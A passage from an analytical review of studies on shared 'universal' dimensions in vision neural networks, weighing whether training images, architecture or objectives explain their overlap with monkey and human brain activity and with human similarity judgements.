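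The seven networks trained on captioned web images all had the same architecture and objective, and their scores were unusually similar. Mahner and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of dataset matters little. But the random groups of networks used for comparison varied in architecture and objective as well as in data. The seven scores may have been so similar because the architecture and objective were fixed, in which case the result suggests that these properties of the learner matter.

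Averaging each network's scores can also hide differences between families of networks. If the 162 networks came from two families of 81, and every dimension recurred perfectly within its own family and never in the other, each network would have an average score of about 0.5. A comparison of the families would then find no difference, even though family determined every feature. The researchers partly ruled this out for architecture by scoring networks only against other kinds of architecture, and these scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the originals. The paper contains no equivalent check for objectives or training images.

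Size and accuracy made no reliable difference either. Universality had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters and −0.04 with accuracy on ImageNet. This fits poorly with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks agree more as they improve, although accuracy on one dataset is a narrow measure of ability.

### Agreement with monkeys and people

Mahner and colleagues reasoned that if the shared dimensions reflect the visual world, they should also resemble those of animals that live in it. They used recordings from two macaques that had seen the same photographs, taken from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. For each network, they used the 50 dimensions to predict activity at 298 recording sites. Predictions were better for networks whose dimensions were more universal on average, with a correlation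 of 0.74.

In about 4.6 million trials, participants had looked at three objects and picked the one least like the other two. Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted these human choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Guessing would predict 33% of the choices correctly. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% and the other half 37%, a consistent but small difference.

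Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had found a similar link with a different method. They divided each layer's activity into principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which it varies most, and got more than 200,000 dimensions. A dimension counted as universal if a weighted combination of another network's activity could usually predict it, which is a looser standard than a one-to-one match. Even so, most dimensions scored near 0, though a small number recurred in nearly every network.

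Chen and Bonner then tried to predict each dimension from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 images. More universal dimensions were easier to predict. The correlation between universality and predictability was 0.61 among networks that differed only in their random start, 0.65 among different architectures and 0.68 among networks trained on different tasks. This was partly because universal dimensions were among the strongest in each network, and the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when they controlled for that. Keeping only a network's five or ten most universal dimensions hardly changed how similar it was to the brain.

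Both studies also found such links in untrained networks. Chen and Bonner found a correlation of 0.84 between universality and similarity to the brain in untrained networks, higher than in trained ones, although the untrained networks' shared dimensions resembled the brain much less closely. Mahner and colleagues found that universality among untrained networks predicted human choices (correlation 0.67) but not activity in the monkeys' cortex. The link with monkeys is therefore better evidence that the networks learned something brains also represent.

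Networks and brains may agree because they receive images of the same world, as the data explanation requires, but they may also share biases. Both process images in stages, and engineers partly modelled convolutional networks on the visual cortex. Huh and colleagues add that human vision evolved for tasks such as recognising objects, which engineers also train networks to do.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022) showed directly that architecture contributes, in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. Untrained networks matched the early visual areas of the human brain about as well as trained ones did, but trained networks matched later areas clearly better. Learning therefore seems necessary for agreement about objects, though a shared bias could still steer that learning. Lampinen and colleagues warn that networks' preference for easy features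 could distort comparisons with brains.

The agreement also has limits. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. The networks fully captured the brain's early responses to real objects, but not its later ones. For artificial objects they captured neither, although people process both kinds of object with the same brain circuits. If shared biases were enough to produce the agreement, it should extend to artificial objects. The networks' failure on these objects is therefore some evidence for shared data, but networks can fail on unfamiliar images for many reasons.

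Mahner and colleagues also measured universality in nine networks that other researchers had made more human-like by training them further to match human judgements of similarity. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, with increases in eight of the nine networks. However, the further training used distillation from a teacher network that had learned from human judgements. The nine networks may have acquired the teacher's other features along with the human preferences, which would be a case of transmission.

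### Changing what the networks see

The suggestion that universal dimensions reflect the visual world is hard to test with these 162 networks, because nearly all of them learned from photographs people took of things that interested them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks mostly suit tasks people find useful and that their test images show everyday objects.

Earlier work gives a reason to expect a larger effect from the images. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) reports controlled comparisons among 224 models, the collection from which Mahner and colleagues took most of their networks. They cite the study for the finding that training data and objectives often matter more than architecture for agreement with brains and behaviour. If training images affect how closely a network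 matches brains, and networks that match brains have more universal dimensions, then the images probably affect universality too. This inference isn't certain, but it suggests that two versions of ImageNet and several collections of web images were too alike for a fair test.

Four of the networks were trained on different subjects but had the same architecture. They all learned without labels, by a method Konkle and Alvarez developed, which trains a network to give similar vectors to different crops of the same photograph. The network trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, barely higher than the average untrained network. The network trained on scenes scored 0.086, and the two trained on collections of objects scored 0.102 and 0.106. A shortage of images can't explain the faces network's low score, since its collection is more than twice the size of the ImageNet collection.

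The data explanation predicts this result. A network trained only on faces had no kettles or chairs to learn from, and it lacks most of the object dimensions that other networks share. But the comparison included only one network for each subject, and the image collections differed in size as well as content. Mahner and colleagues report an association between broader training images and higher universality, and don't claim to have found a cause.

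In a preliminary comparison of networks trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places, Chen and Bonner found that some dimensions recurred strongly in all of them. These dimensions were also the most similar to the human brain. A network can share these few dimensions with the others and still have a low average across all its dimensions. The training images also had features in common, since faces and places both have edges, shading and solid surfaces.

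The Taskonomy networks may be another sign that the images matter. Even those trained to classify objects or scenes averaged only about 0.12, while the median for the whole collection was 0.22. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrowness of the tasks, but the training images, which show the interiors of buildings, are also narrow. Comparing existing networks often can't settle such questions. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, which compares networks with people, faces a similar problem because training method and dataset size are strongly correlated among the networks it covers.

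Training new networks on different kinds of images avoids this. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one transformer from scratch on 10 million images each. One copy received ordinary photographs, such as public Instagram posts and street views, another received satellite images, and the third received microscope images of cells. The researchers then showed the networks everyday photographs and tested how well their activations predicted human brain activity.

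Training made all three networks more like the brain, but the one trained on ordinary photographs ended up the most similar in most of the brain regions tested, including the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. The networks had the same architecture, objective and number of training images, so the difference must come mainly from the content of the images. However, the test used everyday photographs, which may have put the other two networks at a disadvantage, and there was only one network for each kind of image.

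Raugel and colleagues think that satellite and cell images share enough simple regularities with ordinary images to produce the partial match in early visual areas. A bias that acts during training could also produce it, since the three networks learned in the same way. To test these two explanations, researchers could train different kinds of learner on each type of image and compare the networks with one another as well as with brains.
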